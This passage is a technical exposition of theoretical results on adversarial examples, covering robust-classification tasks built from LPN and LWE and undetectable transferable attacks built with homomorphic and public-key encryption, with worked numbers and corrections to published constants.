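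With an error-correcting code, the task has the same form as before, and g takes the place of F_k:

- D₀ consists of the strings (0, Encode(x, g(x))).
- D₁ consists of the strings (1, Encode(x, 1 − g(x))).

The attacker again sets the first bit to 0. Someone with unlimited time can correct up to m/8 changes and compute g, so a robust classifier exists. But no secret key makes g easy to compute, so even with a complete description of the task, no efficient classifier does better than chance against this attack.

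The 2018 task of separating generator outputs from random strings also had a robust classifier that was infeasible to run, but its proof assumed that pseudorandom generators exist. Using an average-case hard function g removes that assumption but makes the task unrealistic, because drawing an input requires computing g, so producing the data also takes exponential time.

Degwekar and colleagues fix this with a one-way permutation f and a "hard-core" bit h(x). A one-way permutation is a one-way function that maps the set of n-bit strings one-to-one onto itself. The hard-core bit is easy to compute from x but infeasible to predict from f(x). They replace the pair (x, g(x)) with (f(x), h(x)). The producer picks x first and computes both parts quickly, while the classifier sees only f(x) and has to predict h(x) from it. The drawback is that the task again depends on a cryptographic assumption.

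Nakkiran doubted that exponentially hard functions occur in nature, and proposed a more realistic reading in which g is too hard for neural networks of a certain size. The construction allows this because it needs only a function that is hard on average for the models under consideration and that some larger model can compute.

### Classifying noisy codewords

The third construction has no label bit. It uses learning parity with noise (LPN), which is learning with errors modulo 2, so an error flips a bit. The natural inputs of class 0 are the codewords of a secret linear code, a set of strings in which the XOR of any two members is also in the set. The natural inputs of class 1 are the same codewords with every bit flipped.

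A learner can work out the whole code from enough labeled samples by Gaussian elimination. It flips the class 1 samples back, collects codewords until new ones are always XORs of old ones, and can then recognize both classes without error. It can also generate new inputs with exactly the natural distribution by XORing a random selection of the collected codewords, and it can state the probability of any string.

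The attacker flips a few bits at random positions. The learner now fails, although a robust classifier exists. Both facts can be explained using parity checks, which are sets of positions where every codeword has an even number of ones. If a set has odd size, a codeword with every bit flipped has an odd number of ones there, so that one check distinguishes the classes.

The creator of the task hides n sparse checks in the code. Each covers t positions, where t is odd and about √n/3, while the strings have m = 8n bits. For n = 1,000,000, there are a million sparse checks, each covering 331 of 8 million positions. With overwhelming probability, no position belongs to more than 331 of them. An attacker who flips 1,000 bits can therefore change the outcome of at most 331,000 checks. For a damaged codeword, at most 331,000 checks come out odd, and for a damaged flipped codeword at least 669,000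 do. Whoever knows the sparse checks can count the odd ones and compare the number with n/2. (The published lemma puts the cut-off at n, evidently a slip, since there are only n checks.)

The checks that a learner finds by elimination are equally valid but dense, typically covering about half of all positions. When an attacker flips 331 random bits, about half of them fall inside any such check, and the number inside the check is almost equally likely to be even or odd.

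To hide the sparse checks, the creator picks n completely random checks, written as the rows of a matrix A. The creator then makes n more checks, each by XORing a new random selection of these rows with one sparse check. The code consists of all strings that pass these 2n checks. Such strings also pass the sparse checks, because XORs of valid checks are valid. But each of the last n checks is a noisy combination of the rows of A, which nobody can distinguish from a random row under the LPN assumption.

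The hardness proof follows the security proof of a public-key encryption scheme that Alekhnovich published in 2003. It gives the learner the full list of 2n checks, which determines both classes, so the learner needs no samples. The proof then makes two replacements:

1. Random checks replace the ones with hidden structure. If this noticeably changed the learner's success rate, the learner could be used to solve LPN.
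2. The code is now random, so a codeword with a few flipped bits is itself an LPN instance, and a uniformly random string can replace it. Again, a noticeable change in the success rate would solve LPN.

After the second step, the learner sees a random string in both classes, because flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string. The learner's success rate is then exactly one half, so its success rate in the original task was at most negligibly higher.

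### Knowing the distribution is not enough

For noisy codewords, robust classification is infeasible even though the learner has a perfect model of the natural inputs. The learner can generate unlimited training data, add the attacker's noise while keeping the correct labels, and train on as much of it as its time allows. In the tasks with a label bit, by contrast, the learner could have failed because it only read that bit and never modeled the inputs. The noisy-codeword task rules out this explanation, so robust classification must be harder than learning the distribution.

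Degwekar and colleagues also consider this task more natural than their others because people had studied decoding noisy codewords long before anyone asked about robust classification. They admit that this judgment is subjective. The input distribution still looks nothing like photographs or text.

The stronger separation comes with a lower tolerance for flipped bits. The efficient classifier withstands about √n flips, which is proportional to √m. In the example above, that is 1,000 flips among 8 million bits, whereas the pseudorandom-function task would allow a million flips for strings of that length.

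It also needs a stronger assumption, because the attacker flips a share of bits proportional to 1/√n, and LPN is easier at lower noise rates. LPN at this rate yields public-key encryption, which Degwekar and colleagues did not know how to get at a constant rate, such as one bit in ten. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) lists authentication protocols with a shared secret as a typical application of constant-rate LPN. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) gives some support for the low-noise assumption by deriving partial hardness at noise rate n^(−0.5) from a worst-case assumption, though only for 2n noisy equations, while the task uses 8n.

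With more noise, the robust classifier becomes infeasible to run. Here the code is random, with 2ⁿ codewords of length 8n, and the attacker can flip a tenth of the bits. The two classes are far enough apart that someone with unlimited time can classify correctly by finding the nearest codeword, but no one knows a trapdoor that works at this noise level. Degwekar and colleagues assume that no trapdoor of polynomial length exists, even one produced by studying the code for an unlimited time. An efficient robust classifier would serve as such a trapdoor, so under this assumption there isn't one.

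### The same task with learning with errors

The LWE version uses numbers modulo q, with q = n³, instead of bits. Class 0 consists of the vectors sᵀA for a random matrix A and all possible s, and class 1 consists of the same vectors with q/2 added to every entry. The trapdoor is a list of sets of entries that add up to 0 modulo q in every vector of class 0. If an attacker changes each of the m entries by at most q/(4m), each sum changes by at most q/4, so anyone with the trapdoor can still recognize class 0. In class 1, every sum with an odd number of terms is shifted by a further q/2.

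Here the attacker may change every entry a little, as in attacks on images, while the LPN version lets the attacker flip a few bits. The trapdoor is also better hidden. Cryptographers can produce a matrix with a trapdoor that even an observer with unlimited time can hardly tell from a random one, whereas the checks in the LPN version are hidden only from efficient observers.

The matrix in this task has no special structure, which has become more important since November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured variants of LWE asymptotically much faster than previously known methods. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer.

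## The task built with fully homomorphic encryption

In all the tasks described so far, the attacker slightly alters a natural input. In the task that Głuch and colleagues first posted in October 2024, and published in revised form at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, the attacker can send any inputs that look natural. These inputs are hard for the defender because it has too few samples, whereas in the tasks with a label bit, cryptography made the inputs hard. Here, encryption keeps the defender from detecting that the inputs are unusually hard.

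### The conditions for a transferable attack

The definition describes a short exchange. Somebody first draws the pair (D, h) from the learning task. The attacker, a circuit of size S_A, reads labeled samples and sends a batch of q queries, x = (x₁, …, x_q). The defender, a circuit of size S_B, receives the batch, reads labeled samples of its own, and returns a list of answers y. Let err(x, y) be the share of the answers that are wrong. The attacker implements a transferable attack with parameters c and s, where s is smaller than c, if it meets two conditions:

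- **Transferability.** For every defender B of size at most S_B, the probability that err(x, B(x)) > 2ε is at least c.
- **Undetectability.** For every circuit B of size at most S_B that outputs a single bit, |Pr[B(x) = 0] − Pr[B(x′) = 0]| ≤ s/2, where x′ is a batch of q natural inputs.

The probabilities include the random choice of the task. The attacker chooses its queries without ever seeing a model, and the defender may train a model specifically for those queries after receiving them.

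The threshold 2ε distinguishes an attack from chance errors. A model with error ε gets about εq answers wrong on a natural batch of q inputs. If q = 16/ε, it gets about 16 wrong, and a standard bound puts the probability of exceeding the threshold of 32 below half a percent. A defender whose error rate exceeds 2ε with high probability is therefore doing worse than a good model would on natural inputs. It may still answer most of the batch correctly, since 2ε can be small.

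Both conditions are meaningful only if the task is learnable to error ε within the defender's budget. Otherwise the attacker could forward natural inputs, which no defender could answer well. Głuch and colleagues state learnability separately, as part of the theorem about their task.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss changed both conditions in 2026. Their version of undetectability compares how often the defender flags single queries. This is mostly a change of form, because a defender that suspects a whole batch can flag every query in it, so comparing flag rates detects whatever a one-bit test would. Their version of transferability is harder for the attacker to meet, because it requires the expected share of wrong answers to be large regardless of ε, whereas an error rate of 3ε would satisfy the older condition however small ε is.

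### Points on a circle

The task starts from a simple problem. The inputs are uniformly random points on a circle of radius 1, and a hidden line through the center divides the circle in half. Points on one side have the answer +1, and points on the other have −1. The line is perpendicular to a random vector w of length 1, and the answer for a point x is h_w(x) = sgn(⟨w, x⟩), the sign of the inner product.

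Encryption works on bits, so the revised version replaces the continuous circle with 2ⁿ equally spaced points and labels each point with an n-bit string. With n = 20, there are about a million points, roughly 0.0003 degrees apart.

If a learner's line is off by an angle θ, it misclassifies two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. Together they take up 2θ of the full 2π, so the error is θ/π. For example, an angle of 1.8° gives an error of 1%.

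To work out how many samples a learner needs, we can move them all onto one half of the circle, because a point with answer +1 carries the same information as the opposite point with answer −1. The line crosses this half once. K samples divide the half-circle into K gaps, counting the two end pieces as one gap. From the answers, the learner can tell which gap contains the line, but not where in the gap it lies.

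The gap that contains the line averages 360°/(K + 1), about twice the size of a typical gap, because a random line is more likely to land in a large one. The best guess is the middle of the gap, which gives an average error of 1/(2(K + 1)). Reaching error ε therefore takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε. No method can do better, because the samples contain no further information about the line.

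A circuit needs gates to read its samples, so a defender limited to size S can read at most S of them. However the defender uses these samples, they leave a small stretch around the line undetermined.

An attacker who wants wrong answers should therefore send points close to the line. In the plain task, the defender would notice. Suppose a batch has 1,600 points, all within 4° of either end of the line. These two arcs cover 16° of the circle, so a natural batch would have only about 71 points there. The defender doesn't need to know where the line is, because a plot of the points would show two dense clusters at opposite ends of the circle and nothing in between. The attacker can add random points to make the clusters less obvious, but this also weakens the attack. Głuch and colleagues prove that simple tasks of this kind have a defense against every attacker, however powerful.

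### Encrypting half of the samples

The full task hides some of the points. Besides the line, it draws a key pair (pk, sk) of a fully homomorphic encryption scheme. The keys are random, like the line, so that no defender can have the secret key built in. The task then produces each labeled sample as follows:

1. Draw a uniformly random point x and compute its answer h_w(x).
2. Toss a fair coin. On heads, output x and h_w(x) as they are.
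3. On tails, encrypt x bit by bit, encrypt h_w(x) as well, and output the two encryptions.

In both cases the input also includes the public key. *Unified Taxonomy in AI Safety*, a poster by Głuch, Nagarajan and Turan on the first version of the work, gives the same three steps but leaves the public key out of the inputs. Anyone who rebuilds the task has to include it, because the learner and the attacker both need the key and can learn about the drawn task only from samples.

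| | Clear half | Encrypted half |
|---|---|---|
| Share of natural inputs | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Input | x, pk | Enc(pk, x), pk |
| Answer given in a sample | h_w(x) | Enc(pk, h_w(x)) |
| Correct answers | h_w(x) only | every ciphertext that decrypts to h_w(x) |
| Who can see where the point lies | everyone | only the holder of sk |
| Who can check an answer | anyone who knows the line | only someone who also holds sk |

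Anyone can tell which half an input comes from, for instance by its length, because ciphertexts are much longer than plain points. The encryption hides only the point's position and answer.

Because encryption is randomized, an encrypted input has very many correct answers, so a rule h(x) that gives one answer per input no longer works. Głuch and colleagues replace it with an error oracle, a function h(x, y) that equals 0 if y is a valid answer to x and 1 otherwise. The oracle compares y with the correct sign for x, after decrypting both if x is encrypted. The error of a model f is the probability that h(x, f(x)) = 1 for a natural input x.

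Neither party has the secret key, so neither can run this oracle, and a defender cannot check its own answers to the encrypted queries. Strictly speaking, the task is also no longer a classification task. It is a generative task, like writing text, where one question has many acceptable answers. The theorem on watermarks, defenses and attacks in the same paper covers only classification, so it does not apply here.

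### Answering an encrypted question

A learner can still reach a small error on both halves. It ignores the encrypted samples and picks a line that agrees with the answers on the clear ones. When it later receives a clear point, it reports which side of the line the point is on. When it receives an encrypted point, it uses the encryption scheme's evaluation procedure to apply the same rule without decrypting the point.

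For example, suppose the circle has only 16 points, numbered 0 to 15, and the learner has concluded that points 3 to 10 have the answer +1 and the others −1. A small circuit can apply this rule to a four-bit number by subtracting 3 modulo 16 and outputting the first bit of the result, which is 0 for +1 and 1 for −1. For point 9, the subtraction gives 6, or 0110 in binary, so the answer is +1. For point 13, it gives 10, or 1010, so the answer is −1.

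If point 9 arrives encrypted, the learner receives four ciphertexts that encrypt the bits 1, 0, 0 and 1. It passes them to the evaluation procedure together with the circuit and gets back one ciphertext that encrypts a 0. This answer is correct, although the learner doesn't know which point it was asked about or what it replied. The number 3, which the learner does know, is part of the circuit and was never encrypted.

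Only this step of the construction needs homomorphic encryption. Subtraction involves borrowing from one digit to the next, and whether to borrow depends on a logical AND of earlier bits, so a scheme that can only add ciphertexts would not be enough. With ordinary public-key encryption and no evaluation procedure, a learner could do no better than guess on the encrypted half of the inputs. It would get half of those wrong, for an overall error of 1/4, so the task would not be learnable to any smaller ε. Homomorphic evaluation therefore helps the defender by making the task learnable. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss later found a different task that is learnable without it.

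The rule is simple enough for a leveled scheme, which supports only circuits with a limited number of layers. Głuch and colleagues use the scheme by Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan, which is secure if it is hard to approximate the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, even very roughly. Encryption turns each bit into many bits, and evaluating a circuit on encrypted inputs multiplies its size by a factor that grows polynomially with the security parameter. This overhead also counts toward the attacker's resource limit, since the attacker has to read and produce ciphertexts.

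A learner could also use the encrypted samples by running the entire training procedure under encryption, with encrypted points and answers as its data, to obtain an encrypted line. On average, this would only double the number of usable samples and would require far more computation.

### The attack, line by line

The attacker begins like any other learner. The numbers below use ε = 0.01 for readability, but the theorem about the attack requires a much smaller ε.

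1. Draw 900/ε labeled samples, here 90,000. Any one of them supplies the public key.
2. Keep the samples from the clear half, of which there are about 45,000.
3. Choose a line through the center that agrees with all their answers. It lies in the same gap between samples as the true line, and that gap averages about 0.008°.
4. Prepare 16/ε queries, here 1,600, and toss a fair coin for each one.
5. On heads, pick a uniformly random point within an angle of 2π(ε + ε/10) of either end of the chosen line, and encrypt it with the public key. Here the angle is just under 4°.
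6. On tails, pick a uniformly random point on the whole circle and leave it unencrypted.
7. Attach the public key to every query and send the batch.

The printed definition of the region in step 5 measures the angle from w, which is perpendicular to the line. But the proofs use the arcs around the two ends of the line, and the attack makes sense only with these arcs. They cover a fraction 4.4ε of the circle, or 4.4% in the example.

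The extra ε/10 in step 5 allows for the attacker's error in locating the line. In the example, it widens the arcs by 0.36° on each side, far more than the attacker's estimate is likely to be off, so the points surround the true line as well as the estimated one.

A good defender answers nearly all of the unencrypted points from step 6 correctly, since they are ordinary natural inputs. The attacker includes them because the defender could detect an attack that lacked the usual unencrypted half. The attacker also tosses a separate coin for each query, as the task itself does, so that the number of encrypted queries varies between batches exactly as it would naturally.

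The poster describes a shorter version in which the attacker sends a single query. A single answer is either right or wrong, so this version can only raise the probability of a mistake. The formal definition requires an error above 2ε with high probability, so the attacker needs a batch of queries large enough that the fraction of wrong answers is likely to be close to its expected value.

The attacker needs only labeled samples, a way to fit a line and the public encryption procedure. It doesn't evaluate anything under encryption, query a model or use the secret key. It knows that its encrypted queries lie in the region where mistakes happen, but not whether a particular query will fool a particular defender.

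The batch looks ordinary to the defender. About half of the queries are unencrypted points, spread evenly around the circle. The rest are ciphertexts, and because the encryption is secure, the defender cannot efficiently tell encryptions of points near the line from encryptions of random points.

Homomorphic evaluation lets the defender answer the encrypted queries, because the task accepts encrypted answers, but it does not help the defender decide whether to raise an alarm. The defender can use its own estimate of the line to check, under encryption, whether a point lies close to the line. It can even count, still under encryption, how many of the 800 or so encrypted points are close. But the result is a ciphertext, which the defender cannot read, so it does not learn whether to raise the alarm.

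The attacker can succeed with fewer resources than the defender. Its budget grows somewhat faster than 1/ε, while the defender may use 1/ε², which is enough to locate the line more precisely than the attacker does. The defender is still unsure about a very thin region around the line, and the attacker's encrypted points fall in that region much more often than natural points do.

### Why the task needs both halves

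The encrypted half of the task lets the attacker ask its hard questions in encrypted form. Without it, we would be back to the plain circle task, and the defender would see the clusters.

Half of the samples are unencrypted so that the attacker can learn where the line is. If all samples were encrypted, a learner could still do well by training under encryption, as described above. The attacker could do the same, but it would get only an encrypted line. Głuch and colleagues conclude that the attacker could then encrypt any point but would not know which points to choose.

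That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an attacker with an encrypted line could evaluate another circuit under encryption that takes a line and some random bits and outputs a point near the line. This would produce an encryption of a suitable point, though the attacker would never see the point. However, the ciphertext would come from the evaluation procedure, whereas natural inputs are freshly encrypted. The definition of homomorphic encryption requires evaluated ciphertexts to decrypt correctly, but it doesn't require them to look like fresh ones. In some schemes they have a different format, so the defender could recognize them immediately.

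The clear half might therefore be unnecessary if the encryption scheme also made evaluated ciphertexts indistinguishable from fresh ones. With the clear half, the standard security condition is enough, because the attacker chooses its points in unencrypted form and then encrypts them the same way the task does.

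## Why the attack works, and how strong it is

Głuch and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small ε, an attacker with at most 10³/ε^1.3 gates fools every defender with at most 1/(100ε²) gates. With probability at least 9/10, the defender answers more than a 2ε fraction of the batch incorrectly, and it has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing the batch from a natural one. They prove the error and detection claims separately. The detection claim relies on the encryption, but the defender would give wrong answers even if it had the secret key.

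### Noticing the attack would break the encryption

Suppose a defender B's probability of raising the alarm is higher by γ on attack batches than on natural ones. A codebreaker who has only the public key can then use B to learn something about a ciphertext.

B needs labeled samples, so the codebreaker has to make some without the secret key. It draws a line at random, so it knows the answer for every point. Unencrypted samples need no key, and to make an encrypted sample, the codebreaker encrypts a point and its answer. It also runs the attacker on such samples to get a batch of queries.

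With ε = 0.01, the batch has 1,600 queries, and each point on a circle of about a million points takes 20 bits. The codebreaker replaces the encrypted points near the line with random points, one bit at a time, which turns an attack batch into a natural one in at most 32,000 steps. B's alarm rate changes by γ over all these steps, so at least one step changes it by γ/32,000 or more. The batches before and after that step differ in a single ciphertext, which encrypts 0 in one and 1 in the other. The codebreaker puts the ciphertext it is trying to read in that place and uses B's alarm as a guess at the hidden bit.

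If γ is 0.1, the codebreaker gains an advantage of about three in a million. Even this small advantage violates the security condition when the keys are long enough. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the security parameter λ, while a negligible advantage shrinks faster than any polynomial grows.

The unencrypted queries don't help B either, since the attacker draws them exactly as the task does and in the same random proportion.

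The argument works however B makes its decision, and it covers every polynomial-time defender, including those with far more than 1/(100ε²) gates. The encryption must withstand a codebreaker somewhat larger than the defender, because the codebreaker runs B and also makes B's samples. If encrypting a sample takes ε^(−0.2) gates, the most the proof allows, the codebreaker needs roughly ε^(−2.2) gates.

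### The lattice problem behind the scheme

The encryption is secure if it is hard to estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice of ℓ dimensions. The assumption is that, for some constant κ between 0 and 1, no efficient algorithm can do this for every lattice to within a factor of about 2^(ℓ^κ). With ℓ = 1,000 and κ = 1/2, that factor is about three billion. LLL, the classic efficient algorithm for the problem, guarantees only a factor exponential in ℓ, so it does not contradict the assumption.

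A smaller κ makes the assumption weaker but the encryption less efficient. If the scheme has to support circuits with d layers of gates, the length of its ciphertexts and the computation needed to evaluate each gate both grow polynomially with d^(1/κ). The circle task needs little depth, since a circuit that decides which side of a line a 64-bit point is on takes around a dozen layers.

The assumption is about unstructured lattices, so attacks that work only on structured variants of learning with errors do not directly apply to it.

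### Why the answers are wrong

On the circle task, the best learner with K samples has an average error of about 1/(2K) on natural inputs, however much it computes.

Głuch and colleagues start from a quick estimate. They put the error of a defender within the budget at about 10ε² or more. The mistakes lie close to the line, and the attacker draws its encrypted points from a region around the line that covers a share of the circle of about ε. So the defender should get about 10ε²/ε = 10ε of the encrypted points wrong. Since only half of the queries are encrypted, its error on the whole batch is about

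½ · 10ε²/ε = 5ε,

which is above the threshold of 2ε.

The estimate uses rough constants. In the full attack, the region covers 4.4ε of the circle, and a defender that uses 1/(100ε²) samples has an average error of 50ε². These two changes nearly cancel, giving 5.7ε.

The argument has a more serious gap. A defender does not have to use a line or be accurate on natural inputs. It could make many errors on most of the circle and unusually few near the line, and then a lower bound on its overall error would imply nothing about its error on the attacker's queries. The full proof has to rule this out.

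### From good answers to an impossible learner

The proof is by contradiction. If the defender did well near the line, we could use it to build a learner for the plain circle task that does better than any learner can.

Consider the points near the two ends of the line, which form four arcs, one on each side of each end. Each arc covers a share ε of the circle. Suppose the defender gets at most a share 10ε of the points in these arcs wrong. The new learner works as follows:

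1. It draws 9/ε additional samples. With probability above 99.9%, at least one of them lands in each of the four arcs.
2. It marks the stretch of the circle that its positive samples span, and likewise for the negative samples. Any point in a marked stretch gets the answer of that stretch, which is always correct.
3. For any other point, it asks the defender.

Each arc contains a sample, so the unmarked points all lie inside the four arcs. The learner can therefore be wrong only in that region, which covers 4ε of the circle. It is wrong on at most a 10ε fraction of the region, so its overall error is at most 4ε · 10ε = 40ε².

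The defender expects encrypted queries and returns encrypted answers, so the learner generates its own key pair, encrypts the points before sending them, and decrypts the replies. It can take as long as it needs, because the limit on learning the circle task applies only to the number of samples. For the same reason, having the secret key would not stop a defender from giving wrong answers.

Reaching an average error of 40ε² takes about 1/(80ε²) samples. The defender has at most 1/(100ε²), and the extra 9/ε samples are too few to make up the difference when ε is below 1/3600. So, except with a small probability, the defender gets more than a 10ε fraction of the points near the line wrong.

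The attacker's arcs are 10% wider than these and centered on its own estimate of the line, so a slightly smaller share of the points in them are hard. Głuch and colleagues allow generously for this and conclude that the defender gets at least a 7ε fraction of the encrypted queries wrong. Half of the 16/ε queries are encrypted, which gives about 56 wrong answers. Chance alone would rarely bring that number down to the threshold of 32.

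### A wrong constant in the lower bound

The proof needs more than a bound on the average error, because a defender might be lucky. Głuch and colleagues therefore claim that a learner with K samples has at most a 3% chance of reaching an error of 1/(2K) or less. This cannot be right, since 1/(2K) is roughly the best learner's average error, and for large K that learner reaches an error this low about 63% of the time.

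The error is in the last step of the proof, which requires a probability above 97% that none of the K samples lands in a region covering 2/K of the circle. But that probability is (1 − 2/K)^K, or about 14% for large K.

The lemma becomes true with a smaller error of about 1/(66K). The probability that the best learner's error is at most t is about 1 − e^(−2Kt), which is about 3% when t is 1/(66K). With this smaller error, the argument above works for defenders that use up to about 1/(2,600ε²) samples.

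The stated budget probably still holds, because it limits gates and a sample takes many gates to read. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, a point needs at least 60 bits, or the grid would be too coarse to show the defender's uncertainty. A gate has two inputs, so a defender with 1/(100ε²) gates can read at most about 1/(3,000ε²) samples in full. Either way, the error affects only a constant factor, so the defender's budget still grows as 1/ε².

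### Can the defender learn from the queries?

The encrypted queries cluster around the line, so a defender might try to learn from the batch itself. It could compute the center of the points without decrypting them and answer with the resulting encrypted estimate of the line.

However, the points center on the attacker's estimate, not on the true line. The attacker made the queries from its 900/ε samples and some coin tosses, so the batch cannot contain more information about the line than those samples do. At worst, the batch gives the defender the equivalent of 900/ε extra samples. When ε is below about 10⁻⁶, this is less than a tenth of the 1/(100ε²) samples that the proof already allows.

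### What the numbers amount to

Głuch and colleagues state the budgets as formulas, without worked examples. Simple arithmetic shows that the theorem is far from any attack that someone might run.

On a batch of 16/ε queries, an error of 5ε means 80 wrong answers, while the definition allows only 32. The attack therefore exceeds the allowed error, but the defender still answers nearly every query correctly. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the defender gets 80 of 160 billion queries wrong.

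The attack is much more impressive when compared with the defender's error rate on natural inputs. A defender with 1/(100ε²) samples has an average error of 50ε² on these inputs, so at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ it would get one answer wrong in about 12 million natural batches. The attack makes mistakes about a billion times more frequent.

The attacker's budget is smaller than the defender's only when ε is tiny. The two formulas, 10³/ε^1.3 and 1/(100ε²), are equal at ε ≈ 7·10⁻⁸:

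| ε | Attacker's gates | Defender's gates | Most that one encryption may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4·10⁵ | 10² | 2.5 gates |
| 7·10⁻⁸ | 2·10¹² | 2·10¹² | 27 gates |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 100 gates |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁴² | 10⁵⁸ | 10⁶ gates |

The last column comes from a condition in the proof. The attacker has to encrypt about 8/ε points, and to keep this within its budget, the proof requires that each encryption use at most ε^(−0.2) gates. With an error ε of 1%, that is only about 2.5 gates. If an encryption uses a million gates, ε must be 10⁻³⁰ or less, and the attacker's budget is then 10⁴² gates. A machine that evaluated 10²¹ gates per second would take about 30 trillion years to evaluate that many gates.

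Much of this comes from the choice of exponents, which simplify the proof but don't describe the attack closely. If each of the attacker's 900/ε samples and 16/ε queries takes a million gates, the total is about 10⁹/ε, which falls below the defender's 1/(100ε²) once ε is under about 10⁻¹¹. At that threshold, both are around 10²⁰ gates, a very large but possible computation.

For larger ε, the attack may still fool defenders with few samples, but the attacker would need more resources than those defenders have. Such an attack would be less surprising, since we should expect an attacker with more data than its victim to know more about where the victim is uncertain.

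The proof also requires that ε not be too small for the keys in use. If 1/ε² exceeded the work needed to break the encryption, a defender within the computational limit could decrypt the queries and notice that they cluster. So 1/ε must grow with the security parameter, fast enough to allow for the computation that encryption takes but no faster than a polynomial.

### A defender with more samples

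A defender can beat this attack by collecting more samples. The figures below assume that the defender always guesses the middle of its gap and that ε is very small. They follow from how random points divide a circle.

| Samples used by the defender | Average number of wrong answers | Probability of more than 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1,000ε²) | 909 | 96% |
| 1/(100ε²) | 91 | 70% |
| 1/(10ε²) | 9 | 3% |
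| 1/ε² | 0.9 | about 2 in 100 billion |

With 1/ε² samples, the defender gets about one answer wrong in the whole batch. It applies its line to the encrypted points and returns the encrypted results without detecting the attack. If 1/ε is polynomial in the input length, so is 1/ε², and this defender is efficient by the usual definition.

"No efficient learner" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in the tasks of Degwekar and colleagues, where one efficient attacker reduces every polynomial-time learner to chance accuracy. The attack here works against every learner up to a fixed size, but a polynomially larger learner defeats it. Only the claim about detection holds against all efficient defenders.

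With 900/ε² samples, the attacker could respond by narrowing its arcs by a factor of ε. The same calculation then gives an error above 2ε for defenders with up to 1/(100ε³) samples. A defender with ten or a hundred times as many samples would again answer well. Whichever side fixes its number of samples first, the other can win by using enough samples. However, the attacker needs only about 90,000ε times as many samples as the defender, a small fraction when ε is tiny.

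If the attacker has many more samples than the defender, it can put all of its encrypted points inside the gap where the defender is still guessing. The defender's line then usually lies to one side of all of them, so it gets about half of the encrypted queries wrong, or about a quarter of the batch. This error is much larger than 5ε, but the attacker no longer has fewer resources than its victims, which is what makes the theorem striking.

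### Many valid answers

Głuch and colleagues point out another limitation themselves: an encrypted query has many valid answers, so the task is not strictly a classification task.

This is hard to avoid with homomorphic encryption. A learner without the secret key can compute the answer to an encrypted question only in encrypted form. If the task required the unencrypted sign, the learner would have to decrypt, and it could then learn other facts about hidden points, such as whether they lie near the line. The attacker can stay hidden only if the learner cannot do this.

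In ordinary classification with two labels, if two models disagree on an input, one of them must be wrong. But two encrypted answers can look completely different and both be correct, or they can hide opposite signs without anyone noticing. A defender therefore couldn't detect errors by training a second model and comparing its answers with the first model's.

Głuch and colleagues say that answers to the task are easy to produce but hard to verify. They contrast this with Zhang and colleagues' attack on watermarks for generated text, which relies on the assumption that judging the quality of an output is easier than producing it.

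In 2026, Gluch and colleagues removed both limitations. Their task has one correct label per input, and their attack works against every polynomial-time defender.

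## Ordinary public-key encryption is enough (2026)

In the task built with homomorphic encryption, a learner has to compute on encrypted points because the encryption hides everything that determines an input's answer. Gluch and colleagues remove the need for this computation by writing the answer next to the ciphertext, much like the extra label coordinate of 2018. The new difficulty is that the attacker must falsify this answer without the defender noticing.

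### The answer next to its encryption

The task uses any public-key scheme that encrypts single bits. Somebody draws a key pair (pk, sk). To make a natural input, the task tosses a coin to get a bit y, encrypts y with the public key, and outputs

(pk, y, Enc(pk, y)), with the answer y.

An attacker may send any string, so the task also needs a correct answer for strings that never occur naturally. For an input (pk′, v, c), the correct answer is the decryption of the ciphertext c under sk if pk′ is the right public key, and 0 otherwise. The answer does not depend on the bit v. On natural inputs, c decrypts to y, so the rule gives y. This requires a scheme that never decrypts wrongly, and Gluch and colleagues suggest Regev's scheme with the random errors capped.

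Learning the task requires no samples. The learner outputs the model "read the bit after the public key", which has error 0 on natural inputs.

The attacker works as follows:

1. Draw one labeled sample and copy the public key from it.
2. Toss two separate coins to get bits y and y′.
3. Send (pk, y′, Enc(pk, y)).

The correct answer is y, the hidden bit. The visible bit y′ has nothing to do with it.

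### An example with small numbers

The toy scheme from the introduction, with q = 97 and secret key (12, 31), is enough to run the attack by hand. Let the public key be four encryptions of 0:

((3, 8), 91), ((20, 5), 6), ((41, 60), 26), ((66, 13), 29).

To encrypt a 1, add the first and third entries to get ((44, 68), 20), then add 48 to the last number to get the ciphertext ((44, 68), 68). To encrypt a 0, add the second and fourth entries to get the ciphertext ((86, 18), 35).

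A natural input with answer 1 consists of the public key, a visible 1 and the ciphertext ((44, 68), 68). Suppose the attacker's coin tosses give y = 1 and y′ = 0. The attacker then sends the same ciphertext with a visible 0. The owner of the secret key computes the mask, 17, and subtracts it from 68 to get 51. This is 46 steps from 0, above the threshold of 24, so the correct answer is 1, but a model that reads the visible bit answers 0.

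In the toy scheme, a defender could check the visible bit by trying all 16 ways to select entries from the list of four, but a list of 1,000 entries allows 2^1000 selections, which is too many to try.

Four kinds of input are possible:

| Visible bit | Hidden bit | Correct answer | Share of natural inputs | Share of the attacker's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
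| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Half of the attacker's inputs are therefore ordinary. If the attacker instead always made the two bits differ, it would fool the bit-reading model every time, but a defender who expected this could answer with the opposite of the visible bit and never be wrong. With independent coins, the visible bit is useless to every defender. An error rate of one half is also the most that any attack can guarantee when there are only two answers, since a defender can always toss a coin.

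### Answering correctly would break the encryption

The claim is that every polynomial-size defender B answers the attacker's input wrongly with probability at least 1/2 minus a negligible amount.

Suppose instead that B is right with probability 1/2 + γ. A codebreaker receives the public key and a ciphertext c that encrypts an unknown random bit y. It picks a random bit y′, gives B the input (pk, y′, c), and uses B's answer as its guess. This input is distributed exactly like the attacker's inputs, so the guess is right with probability 1/2 + γ.

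B may also request labeled samples. The codebreaker can make them without the secret key by encrypting random bits and labeling each ciphertext with its bit.

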